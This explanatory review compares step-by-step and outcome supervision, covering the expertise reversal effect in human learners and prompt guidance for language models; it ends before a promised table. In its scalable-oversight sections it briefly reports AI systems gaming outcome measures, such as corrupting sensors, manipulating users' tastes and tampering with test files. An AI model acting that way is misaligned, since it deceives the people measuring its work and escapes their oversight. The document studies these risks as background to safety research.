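# When step-by-step supervision stops helping as learners surpass their teachers

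## What step-by-step supervision is and what a reversal would look like

Step-by-step supervision means giving a learner feedback on each step of a piece of work, not only on the result. Machine-learning researchers usually call this process supervision, and call feedback on the final result alone outcome supervision. The learner and the teacher (whoever supplies the guidance or marks) can each be a person or an AI model.

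Detailed guidance tends to help human beginners but can hinder people who already know the task, a pattern that educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Whether something similar happens to models matters to AI developers because they want to keep supervising models that outperform their human supervisors. This problem is known as scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. A weaker teacher's supervision might still improve such a system's performance or might limit it, and whether it keeps the system safe is a separate question.

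### A right answer with a wrong step

The two kinds of feedback are easiest to tell apart on a solution where they disagree. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print one that a language model wrote. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model's solution, slightly tidied, runs like this:

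- Step 1: he goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
- Step 2: "there are 2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
- Answer: 12.

Outcome supervision compares only the final answer, 12, with the answer key, so it gives the solution full marks despite the error in step 2. Process supervision marks step 1 as correct and step 2 as incorrect, because there are not two days in a day. Training on the outcome mark would make the model slightly more likely to write steps like step 2 again, while training on the step marks would make it less likely.

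Solutions like this are common enough to matter. Uesato and colleagues trained one model only on whether its final answers to school arithmetic problems were right, and another on full solutions written by people. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). But among the problems they answered correctly, the answer-only model made at least one bad step 19.8% of the time, against 11.4% for the other. Depending on whether one human rater or both had to spot the error, the 19.8% could be from 8% to 32% and the 11.4% from 5% to 18%.

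Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that when a final answer is wrong, outcome feedback reveals only that there is a mistake somewhere, while process feedback, which marks each step, also shows where it is. Process feedback takes more human labour, however. A computer can compare a final answer with a key, but Lightman and colleagues had to pay people to judge steps, and they collected 800,000 judgements on 75,000 solutions.

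### Learning from reward

Much of this feedback reaches models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares it to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody tells the child the correct angle of the handlebars, but staying up is good and falling off is bad. A language model tries a problem, a checker scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make what it did in its better attempts more likely.

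One common method lets the model try the same problem several times and compares the attempts. Suppose it makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and exactly one succeeds. The program subtracts the average reward, 1/8, from each reward and divides by the spread (the standard deviation), which gives the success a score of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. It then pushes the model toward the success and, more gently, away from each failure. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

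How often does that happen? If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

a formula that *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. For eight attempts it comes to 99% when the model succeeds half the time, about 8% when it succeeds once in a hundred tries, and less than 1% when it succeeds once in a thousand. Researchers call a reward that comes only at the end, and is then nearly always zero, a sparse reward. The problem is not confined to exotic tasks. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming exercises, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 83% of attempts earned nothing and 74% of groups gave no learning signal.

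Even a mixed group carries little information. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per attempt, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it conveys about 0.08 bits. A single attempt at a hard reasoning problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes).

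Feedback on steps can provide some signal when every attempt fails. *RLVP* (2026) describes four attempts at one software bug that all fail the final test, so each gets an outcome reward of zero. If the training program also gives a bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for destructive commands or tampering with the test files, the four attempts get different rewards and the model has something to learn from. This mechanism is a reason to expect step feedback to matter most for weak learners, who nearly always fail. Once a learner succeeds about half the time, the outcome reward is at its most informative and step feedback has less to add.

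Step scores from a better teacher don't always help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find paths through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model never succeeded at the start. Two of the methods they tried score a step by having a model finish the solution many times from before and after that step, then comparing the success rates. If no attempt succeeds, the step scores are all zero, as is the outcome reward. Prakash and Buvanesh then supplied one of these methods with helper models that could solve about 65% or 85% of the networks. This produced nonzero step scores, but the learner still solved nothing, and its answers often decayed into repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the learner for their scores to be useful. The learner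 did improve when they mixed in smaller networks, with five branches of five points each, and left the reward unchanged.

### Showing, scoring and checking

"Supervision" covers three jobs that are easy to confuse. A teacher can show the learner how to do a step, as in a worked example. A teacher can score the learner's own steps to guide its training. A teacher can also check steps to catch bad work before it does harm, whether or not the learner improves.

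Showing steps requires the teacher to produce good ones, and a learner that copies faithfully will also copy the bad ones. To score steps, the teacher only has to tell better ones from worse, including ones it would never have thought of. Scoring is often easier, but it has limits too. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) notes that a chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's.

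Checking sometimes takes very little skill. A short program can detect that a model has edited the test files, even if it can't fix bugs itself. Anthropic has published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote over 11 days, largely on its own, in the programming language Lean. The Lean checker can verify every step of that proof, though it could not have found the proof itself. Both examples depend on rules that somebody could write down in advance, and much of the work people want from AI has no such rules.

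A reversal in one job therefore need not bring a reversal in another. A teacher whose demonstrations would make a strong learner worse may still be a decent judge of that learner's steps. A checker may lower a model's score by blocking shortcuts that happened to work, and still be well worth having. And a marker whose marks still raise a model's score may miss a dangerous step.

### The shapes a reversal can take

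Two quantities make a reversal precise. The teacher-learner gap is the teacher's score on a task minus the learner's, so it is negative once the learner is ahead. The benefit of guidance is the learner's score with guidance minus their score without it. A graph can show the benefit on the vertical axis and the gap on the horizontal axis, with the weakest learners on the left and those who have surpassed the teacher on the right.

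In a full reversal, guidance that improves the performance of weaker learners worsens that of stronger ones. A curve of the guidance's effect against learner ability would start above zero and fall below it. The curve need not cross zero exactly where the learner and teacher are equally able.

In a partial reversal, the benefit of guidance also shrinks as learners improve, but the effect is clear for only weak or only strong learners. Usually, guidance clearly helps weak learners and neither helps nor harms strong ones. It can also clearly harm strong learners without clearly helping weak ones.

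A ceiling is a level, usually near the teacher's own, at which continued guidance holds the learner. In the purest case, the learner ends up at the teacher's score wherever it started. The benefit then equals the teacher's score minus the learner's starting score, so the curve is a straight line that crosses zero where the two scores are equal.

Some invented numbers show how these differ. The teacher scores 70 throughout.

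| Learner's score alone | Gap | With guidance, full reversal | With guidance, partial reversal | With guidance, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +30 | 55 | 55 | 70 |
| 60 | +10 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| 80 | −10 | 77 | 80 | 70 |
| 95 | −25 | 88 | 95 | 70 |

A ceiling and the other kind of full reversal look similar on the graph of benefits, since the benefit drops below zero in both. They differ in the guided scores. Under a ceiling, the strongest learner falls back to 70. In the other kind of reversal, it loses seven points but remains well ahead of its teacher, which suggests that the guidance interferes with the learner without replacing what it knows.

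Partial reversals need the most caution. A learner that already scores 95 out of 100 cannot gain ten points, so a benefit that fades toward zero may reflect an easy test rather than the teacher. The curve may also not be highest at its left end, since the helpers in Prakash and Buvanesh's work did not help their beginner. The clearest evidence against a reversal would be a curve that stays above zero on the far right, where the teacher is weaker than the learner.

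### Why the question matters for AI

Researchers have proposed process supervision to make models more accurate and keep them safe. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that these two aims can go together. Safety methods often reduce performance, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. In OpenAI's tests on mathematics, rewarding each correct step gave better results than rewarding correct final answers, so the tax was negative. OpenAI added that nobody knew how broadly this result would apply beyond mathematics.

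The safety argument for step-by-step supervision is that outcome measures can be gamed. Ought, a research organisation that built tools for reasoning, warns in *The spectrum* (2022) that a capable enough system will raise whatever measure its trainers use, if need be by compromising the sensors or corrupting the institutions that do the measuring. If people instead approve each step because it makes sense in advance, there is no outcome measure to game. In a milder example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could learn to nudge them toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, the assistant earns nothing from a later change in those tastes. Uesato and colleagues offered this as a reason for further work, and their arithmetic experiments could not test it.

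Scalable oversight has had two meanings, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term to mean making good use of limited human oversight, a problem even for an expert overseer who is short of time. The 2022 definition concerns an overseer who may be outmatched, and only this meaning directly raises the question of a reversal. Methods for that case remain unproven in practice. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that techniques such as debate between models might not scale to superhuman systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes models that grade individual steps among these methods, but notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics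 and code, and that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks step labels to learn from.

Process supervision requires more of the overseer than outcome supervision does. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout. Anyone who can measure a chip's area and power consumption can reward a model for a better layout, but rewarding the individual design steps requires knowing how to lay out a chip. A model that has surpassed its teachers may take steps that none of them understand.

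## Human learners: worked examples help novices and can hold back the more advanced

A worked example is a problem shown with every step of its solution. Sweller and Cooper found in 1985 that students learned more from worked examples paired with practice problems than from practice problems alone. In the 1990s Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller predicted that this kind of advantage could reverse as students improve. They reported such reversals in 1998 and had named the pattern the expertise reversal effect by 2003.

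*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) traces the idea back to research that Cronbach started in the 1960s on cases in which the best way to teach depends on the student. Most of the traits that researchers tried, such as scores on general aptitude tests, gave inconsistent results, but prior knowledge gave more consistent ones. In 1976 Tobias reviewed studies in which structured lessons with feedback helped students with unfamiliar material but made no significant difference with familiar material, which is a partial reversal.

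### Trainees who outgrew their examples

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller followed the same trainees as they gained experience. Many other studies of expertise compare beginners with a separate, more advanced group, who may differ in age or schooling as well as knowledge. In this study, all the trainees did the same practice sessions in a narrow technical skill over several weeks. At different stages, the researchers compared two ways of teaching new material by testing the trainees and asking them to rate their mental effort.

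Two of these experiments, which Kalyuga, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller published in 2001, compared worked examples with problem solving. The trainees were mechanical trade apprentices learning about relay circuits, in which electrically operated switches control a machine. Some studied a series of worked examples, others got problems to solve, and all then took tests.

In the first experiment, 24 apprentices learned to write programs for the circuits. Early on, those who studied examples scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than those who solved problems, a lead that puts the average member of one group ahead of about 82% of the other. They also reported less mental effort. With more training, their lead shrank to 0.23. In the second experiment, another 24 apprentices, who already knew something about the task, wrote switching equations, which express in symbols when a circuit is on. The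 two groups started roughly level, with the problem solvers 0.26 ahead. After training, on circuits with more parts, the problem solvers led by 0.75.

Neither experiment shows a full reversal by itself. Worked examples lost most of their advantage in one and had none at the start in the other. The advantage did reverse in other experiments in the series, as the figures in Kalyuga's review show. These figures are again in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the trainees with more guidance scored higher.

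| More guidance compared with less | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples or problems (circuit programs) | +0.90 | +0.23 |
| Worked examples or problems (switching equations) | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Worked examples or free exploration (switching equations) | +0.69 | −0.33 |
| Wiring diagram with or without text (fault-finding) | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated diagram with or without narration | +1.18 | −0.62 |

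The experiments were small, with 17 to 38 people at each stage. The effect of guidance changed most with the wiring diagrams. Beginners learned far more when the explanations were inside the diagram, but after training they learned more from the bare diagram and rated it easier to study. All the experiments gave guidance during study and tested people afterwards, so the results measure what people learned from guidance, which may differ from how well they work while following it.

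A larger experiment shows what such material looks like, and how delicate the result can be. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, taught 185 engineering students to calculate the total resistance of simple circuits. In one problem, an aquarium has a pump with a resistance of 20 ohms and a light with a resistance of 40 ohms, in parallel on a 5-volt battery. The lesson's method takes three steps:

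- Step 1: divide the voltage by each resistance, which gives 0.25 amps through the pump and 0.125 amps through the light.
- Step 2: add the currents, which gives 0.375 amps.
- Step 3: divide the voltage by the total current, which gives about 13.3 ohms.

Reisslein and colleagues used a test given one week before the lessons to divide the students into 92 who knew less about circuits, averaging 4.5 points out of 12, and 93 who knew more, averaging 9.8. They then randomly assigned the students in each group to one of three lessons. The first lesson gave a worked example before each similar problem, the second gave the example after the problem, and the third used examples that left out more and more steps. Every lesson had 12 steps for the student to fill in, and the program showed the correct answer after each attempt.

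On test problems much like those in the lesson, the less knowledgeable students averaged 11.52 points out of 12 with examples first and 10.76 with problems first. The more knowledgeable students did better with problems first, averaging 11.84 against 11.25. This interaction between knowledge and method was statistically significant, but nearly everyone scored close to full marks, which limited how far the methods could differ. The test also included harder problems that used the same principles in a different order. On these, both groups averaged higher with examples first (5.64 against 5.10 for the less knowledgeable students and 9.21 against 8.63 for the more knowledgeable), although the differences between methods were not significant.

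Students who tackled the problems first weren't shown a solution beforehand, but they still saw the correct answer to each step as soon as they had tried it. The result is therefore evidence against showing advanced learners the steps in advance, but not against marking the steps they take, as process supervision does.

### Why correct guidance could do harm

Kalyuga explains the effect with cognitive load theory, an account of learning that Sweller and others built around the limits of working memory. Working memory is what a person can consciously hold and manipulate at one time, and new information fills it quickly. Long-term memory has no practical limit. It stores knowledge in organised patterns called schemas, which let a person treat many details as one thing. A beginner looking at the aquarium problem has to keep track of a voltage, two resistances, two currents and the rules that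 connect them, while a practised student recognises the whole arrangement as two resistors in parallel.

Someone with no schema for a task has to search for a solution by trying one operation after another and checking whether each helped. The search can take up so much working memory that little is left for noticing the pattern that would make the next problem easier. A worked example removes the need to search by showing the beginner what to attend to and what to do next, as a schema would.

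Now suppose the student already knows the shortcut 1/R = 1/20 + 1/40, which gives 13.3 ohms in one line. The three-step solution reaches the same answer by another route. A student who reads it has to match each step to something familiar and check that the two agree, which takes up working memory and teaches very little. Cognitive load theorists call this extraneous load. Kalyuga expects this load to do the most harm when learners cannot ignore the explanation, as when it sits in the middle of a diagram they need to read.

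On this account, an intermediate learner needs guidance on the unfamiliar parts of a task and none on the rest. A learner's level depends on the task as well as the person, so the same student could be advanced in one lesson and a beginner in the next. Lee, Plass and Homer, in a 2006 study that Kalyuga describes, gave middle-school students a computer simulation of a gas. Some versions added pictures to the labels, such as a burner for temperature. When the lesson dealt with two properties of the gas at a time, the pictures helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it dealt with three at once, the pictures helped both groups.

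Some beginners also know too little for guidance to help. A 2003 study by Seufert compared students with three levels of prior knowledge as they learned from scientific text and pictures. The least knowledgeable students lacked the basic concepts and could not use the help, much as the beginner model in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments gained nothing from its stronger helpers. The middle group benefited from the help, and the strongest did slightly worse with it, though not significantly so. Kalyuga counts Seufert's middle group as the novices, which is reasonable under the theory, but that choice was made after the results were known.

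Skilled people may also do worse for reasons other than redundant explanation. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* brings together similar patterns from several fields. In sports experiments, novices performed well when they concentrated on technique and accuracy, but those conditions hindered experts, who did better when they had to be fast. This is probably because paying attention to each movement disrupts a skill that is normally automatic. The experts were not trying to reconcile two explanations, so this effect may resemble the classroom effect only in its outcome.

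### How large the effect is

Kalyuga's review covers experiments with more than 2,200 students. For each experiment, Kalyuga subtracted a method's benefit to more advanced learners from its benefit to novices. The differences ranged from 0.45 to 2.99 standard deviations, and Kalyuga summarised them with the midpoint of that range, 1.72. If the effects on the two groups are equal and opposite, that is a gain of about 0.86 for novices and a loss of about 0.86 for more advanced learners. The midpoint depends only on the two most extreme results, so it is a poor guide to the typical difference.

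A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod gives a better estimate. It pools 176 effect sizes from 60 studies, according to a summary in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support, by 0.505 standard deviations, which means the average well-supported novice would outscore about 69% of novices who had little support. Students with more prior knowledge learned more with low support, by 0.428 standard deviations, so the average advanced student with little support would outscore about two-thirds of those who had a lot. The two effects add up to 0.93, slightly more than half of Kalyuga's figure.

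The pooled results show a full reversal, even though many of the individual experiments show only one half of it. Kalyuga had already found that partial reversals are more common than full ones. This is expected with small groups, because an experiment with 20 people in each condition will often miss a true difference of 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations. An experiment that shows only one half of the reversal is therefore weak evidence against the other half.

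Learning and the Brain reports that the effect is strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and that there are few studies of primary schools. Malamed, in *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*, gives the number of participants as 5,924 and adds that giving help to novices has a stronger effect than withholding it from experts. For a teacher who has to use one method with a class split equally between novices and experts, too much help would be slightly better than too little.

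### Doubts about the effect and its cause

Learning and the Brain describes another explanation for the reversal, based on motivation rather than working memory. According to self-determination theory, people are better motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and free to act for themselves. Detailed guidance can make a beginner feel competent, but it may leave an advanced student bored and constrained, and so learning less. Kalyuga partly agrees, suggesting that excessive load may itself put learners off, which would strengthen the effect, and calls for more research on motivation in the 2007 review. Boredom has no obvious counterpart in the training of a language model, so the more of the reversal it explains, the less reason there is to expect the same effect in models.

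Ratings of mental effort support the memory explanation, since advanced learners tend to rate heavily guided material as harder than the plain version. But these ratings are subjective, and a bored student might also call a lesson hard work. A 1998 study by Yeung, Jin and Sweller used less subjective measures to compare two places to put the definitions of difficult words. Fifth-grade students understood a text better with the definitions printed above the words, while university students did better with a glossary at the end. The time students spent consulting definitions fitted the idea that the university students were processing information they did not need. Only the explanation for the reversal relies on people's impressions, since the reversal itself appears in comprehension scores.

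Less guidance might also help advanced learners by making them think. McNamara and colleagues found in 1996 that knowledgeable readers did better on problem-solving and inference questions after reading a science text with gaps in its explanations than after reading a fuller version. They proposed that filling the gaps had kept these readers active. The fuller version helped all readers on questions about what the text stated.

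Another problem is that some of the studies in Kalyuga's review compared different groups of people and assumed that students with more years of schooling were the experts. Kalyuga was also surprised to find full reversals mostly in studies that compared different people, and less often in studies that trained the same people. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, Rey and Fischer (2013) avoided the problem by creating the difference in expertise themselves. They gave 93 students an introductory text on statistical analysis, and randomly chose which of them became the "experts" by getting a version with extra examples and illustrations. They then randomly chose which students saw explanations in a computer program on the subject. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember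 it.

Reading one better introductory text adds only a little expertise, so the reversal Rey and Fischer found is notable. Their random assignment also makes age or schooling an unlikely cause. The difference they found between applying and remembering resembles the one among McNamara's readers. It fits less well with the results of Reisslein and colleagues, who found the reversal on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones. Nobody seems to have a good account of which tests will show the effect.

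This is harder to settle because the theory is flexible. *The influence of the order and congruency*, a paper on correct and faulty worked examples, observes that the original statement of the effect doesn't specify whether expertise makes a teaching method more or less valuable. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples*, a study of primary-school science, cites contradictory findings, including one in which worked examples of mathematical argument were particularly effective for students who already knew more. The meta-analysis answers part of this objection, because it tests for a reversal in one specified direction and finds it on average, but a teacher still can't tell beforehand which lessons will be exceptions.

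### Deciding when to withdraw help

Teachers can respond to the reversal by removing guidance as students improve, which educational psychologists call fading. In backward fading, the first example is complete, the next leaves out the last step, the one after that leaves out the last two, and so on until the student solves whole problems. Some researchers who train language-model agents withdraw a teacher model in a similar way.

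Like fixed guidance, a fixed schedule for removing worked steps can help some students and hold back others. The third lesson in Reisslein and colleagues' experiment used backward fading, and it did no better overall than the other two. On the unfamiliar problems, the less knowledgeable students averaged 3.70 points with fading, against 5.64 with a full example before each problem. That difference may be due to chance, but the researchers suspected that the steps had disappeared before these students were ready. Reisslein had tested the pace directly in a 2005 dissertation. Compared with going straight to practice problems, slow fading raised the scores of less knowledgeable students by 0.51 standard deviations and lowered those of more knowledgeable students by 0.42.

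The alternative is to keep checking what each student can do. Ordinary tests are slow, so Kalyuga and Sweller developed a quick one that shows a problem briefly and asks only for the first step toward a solution. Given 3x − 5 = 7, for instance, a beginner might write 3x = 7 + 5, while a practised student might go straight to x = 4. The more steps a student correctly skips, the more developed their schema is likely to be. Correlations between scores on these tests and scores on conventional tests were as high as 0.92, and the quick tests took as little as a fifth of the time. For problems that people can solve in several ways, or by drawing, Kalyuga used a variant in which the computer shows a possible step and the student quickly judges whether it is correct.

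Kalyuga built the second kind of test into a computer tutor for problems about motion. Students moved up a level if they correctly judged every step before the final number and rated the problem's difficulty below 5 on a nine-point scale. Otherwise they repeated the level. Each new level supplied fewer of the steps. Kalyuga included the difficulty rating because two students can reach the same answer with very different amounts of effort, and the one who is struggling may still need help.

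Adapting instruction to the learner seems to matter more than the exact rule used to adapt it. In two experiments with algebra tutors, students whose guidance adapted to their test results gained more knowledge than students whose guidance did not, by 0.46 and 0.55 standard deviations. In the experiment on motion problems, adaptive guidance also reduced study time and reported effort, and a rule based only on a quick test worked about as well as one that also used difficulty ratings. A study of air traffic control training found that adapting the tasks helped by 0.58 standard deviations, but that the choice among several adaptation procedures made no difference.

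Experiments that let students control their own lessons have had mixed results, more often bad than good. Kalyuga's explanation is that people who know little about a subject cannot judge what they need. Sharing the decision looks more promising. In a pilot study on dietetics, students who chose from a set of suitable tasks picked by a computer scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than those for whom the computer made every choice. For medical schools, *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* recommends that teachers withdraw support according to a trainee's assessed stage of development, not simply by year of training.

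### Experts in a narrow sense, with a teacher who is right

Guidance can evidently start to hinder learners long before they master a subject, since the "experts" in these experiments had only modest expertise. Kalyuga uses the word for anyone who is fluent in a specific class of tasks, so even a preschool child could be an expert at certain kinds of paper-folding. Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* also distinguishes this sense from high-level professional expertise. Reisslein and colleagues' more knowledgeable students had scored at least 7 out of 12 on a test of elementary circuit theory, and the apprentices in the earlier studies had a few weeks of training.

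Worked examples stopped helping the apprentices, and sometimes did harm, even though the people who wrote the examples still knew much more about circuits. This suggests that detailed guidance could become counterproductive for an AI model before it catches up with its teacher. The experiments offer no evidence about what happens after the model overtakes the teacher.

The guidance in these lessons was correct, but it held advanced students back because it repeated what they knew or distracted them from using it. A supervisor who understands a task less well than the learner can do a different kind of harm, by recommending wrong steps or rejecting right ones. Adaptive tutors don't protect against this, because they withdraw help based on how the student's steps compare with solutions already known to be right.

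## Language models given detailed instructions in the prompt

The simplest way to guide a language model is to write the guidance into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model itself, so it is the closest machine parallel to giving a student a worked example. Unlike the students, who took their tests without the guidance, a model can still refer to it while answering.

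### Rules that helped one model but not the next

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three OpenAI models on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a standard set, using three prompts. The first was just the question. The second added "Let's think step-by-step" and asked for the reasoning before the answer. The third, a rule-heavy prompt, told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, show all its arithmetic and label its final answer. Khan wrote these rules to prevent mistakes that weaker models had made in early trials.

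| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step-by-step prompt | Rule-heavy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The rule-heavy prompt came first on the two weaker models but fell behind the step-by-step prompt on gpt-5. Khan calls this the Prompting Inversion.

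A problem about party gifts shows how the rules could help. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of attendees don't show up. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o allowed for the absent guests twice. It worked out that 12 friends would come, multiplied 12 by 0.75 to get 9 bags, and answered $18. With the rules, it took "per invited guest" literally, multiplied 16 by 0.75 to get 12 bags, and correctly answered $24.

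Reading literally had the opposite result on gpt-5. In another problem, Suzy's iPhone is 1 year old, Ben's is "two times older" than Suzy's, and Brandon's phone is four times older than Ben's. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-5 took "two times older" to mean twice as old, which makes Ben's phone 2 years old and Brandon's 8, the expected answer. With the rules, it added two years to Suzy's one, which made Ben's phone 3 years old, and it eventually answered 12.

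### How far to trust the inversion

Khan worked alone and ran each prompt once per problem, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary. On gpt-4o, the rule-heavy prompt's lead over the step-by-step prompt was only four problems. Khan counts exactly four that the step-by-step prompt got wrong and the rule-heavy prompt got right, which means that the two prompts did equally well on each of the other 96. If neither prompt were really better, each of the four would be a coin toss, and the chance of all four favouring the same prompt would be

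2 × (1/2)^4 = 12.5%.

At least two of the step-by-step prompt's four failures are also doubtful. One problem asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so 17 is a sensible answer, and gpt-4o gave it with the step-by-step prompt. The answer key has 18, because the rule stated in the problem doesn't fit the sequence. Without that problem only three failures are left, and three coin tosses all land the same way 25% of the time. In another doubtful case, a problem about a runner's sprints, the response ends in the correct answer.

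The loss on gpt-5 has better support. The rule-heavy prompt got 79 of the 1,317 problems wrong and the step-by-step prompt got 48 wrong. Even in the case least favourable to Khan, where the two prompts never failed on the same problem, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The model's identity is less clear, because Khan lists it as gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, and the date in that name is well before OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public.

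The reversal on gpt-5 is only partial. The rule-heavy prompt did worse than the light hint of the step-by-step prompt, but it tied with the bare question at 1,238 correct answers each. Compared with the bare question, the rules gained seven points on gpt-4o-mini, nine on gpt-4o and none on gpt-5.

Some of those gains may come from how Khan's program read the answers. It looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only the rule-heavy prompt required, and often had to fall back on the last number in the reply. If a model wrote "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)", the program would record 40. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that popular testing software had the same weakness and substantially understated how well models did on GSM8K without examples in the prompt. Such misreadings would mostly lower the scores of Khan's other two prompts,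 so they could inflate the benefit of the rules on the weaker models but are unlikely to explain the loss on gpt-5.

### Worked examples in the prompt

There is more evidence of harm from worked examples than from rules. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that putting examples in the prompt "consistently degrades" the performance of DeepSeek's R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems at length. The paper gives no figures for the loss, but it advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

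Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five smaller reasoning models in *From Harm to Help*. For each test problem, they took similar problems from a large collection and put them in the prompt with detailed solutions that R1 had written. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%. As with the apprentices, the examples did harm while the teacher was still better than the learners. R1 is a stronger model than all five, and two of them had trained on its solutions.

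The models often copied steps from the example that didn't fit the new problem. One test problem was to find ways to choose chairs from a row without choosing three consecutive chairs. The example ruled out two in a row, and its useful lesson was to list the forbidden combinations. The model skipped the list and ruled out every adjacent pair. Wang, Liang and colleagues then had models compare the two problems, write down what carried over, and solve the new one without seeing the example's solution. This raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the AIME from 34% to 48%, so the examples did contain something worth learning.

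*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the same guidance on weaker and stronger learners. The researchers gave three models of similar size, all released in 2024, randomly chosen worked examples from the GSM8K training set and averaged the results over ten runs. Mathstral specializes in mathematics, while Llama and Qwen are general-purpose models. The ranges below cover prompts with one to 16 examples, with scoring that largely ignores formatting mistakes.

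| Model | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Examples from GSM8K | Examples the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 78.0–80.3% | 72.8–77.7% |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 72.0–74.2% | 81.6–83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 81.3–87.6% | 89.4–89.6% |

Compared with the bare question, the GSM8K examples produced a full reversal, raising the score of the weakest model, Llama, by more than 10 points and lowering the scores of both stronger models. But the loss didn't grow with ability, since Qwen scored higher than Mathstral on the bare question and lost less. The result also depends on the comparison, as Khan's does. Llama sometimes stated an answer before doing any reasoning, and the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised its score by 14 points, slightly more than the examples did. The phrase raised the other two models' scores by only about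 2 points each. Compared with that phrase, the examples made all three models worse.

Cheng and colleagues found a partial reversal with a wider range of models. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in every prompt and corrected how the software read answers. Examples still helped a very small Llama model and two older models, but stronger models generally did as well or better without them. Better examples, written by R1 or another advanced model, made little difference. Cheng and colleagues draw the parallel with human novices.

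The decline in benefit as models get stronger may not hold among the weakest models. *Beyond Poetry* (2026) tested five models on writing maqamat, classical Arabic tales in rhymed prose. Examples helped GPT-4o most and barely affected the newer GPT-5.4-mini, but structured prompts and examples made the weaker open models less reliable. Seufert's least knowledgeable students could not use help either. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, describes a similar decline, in which rule-based additions to the prompt improved weak models but made strong ones worse. But some 300 lines of those instructions had been tuned to a weaker model's failings, so the stronger model may have suffered from instructions meant for another model rather than from detail itself.

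### Instructions for longer tasks

Newer models often work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, and developers give them "skill documents" that explain how to do particular jobs. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether the level of detail in these documents matters. They chose 30 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that covers fields from finance to robotics, and rewrote each task's documents in four ways. One version stated general principles, another was a detailed checklist, and two gave a procedure of medium detail, one with a worked example and one without. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each tried every task five times with each rewritten version, five times with the original documents, and five times with no documents.

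The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

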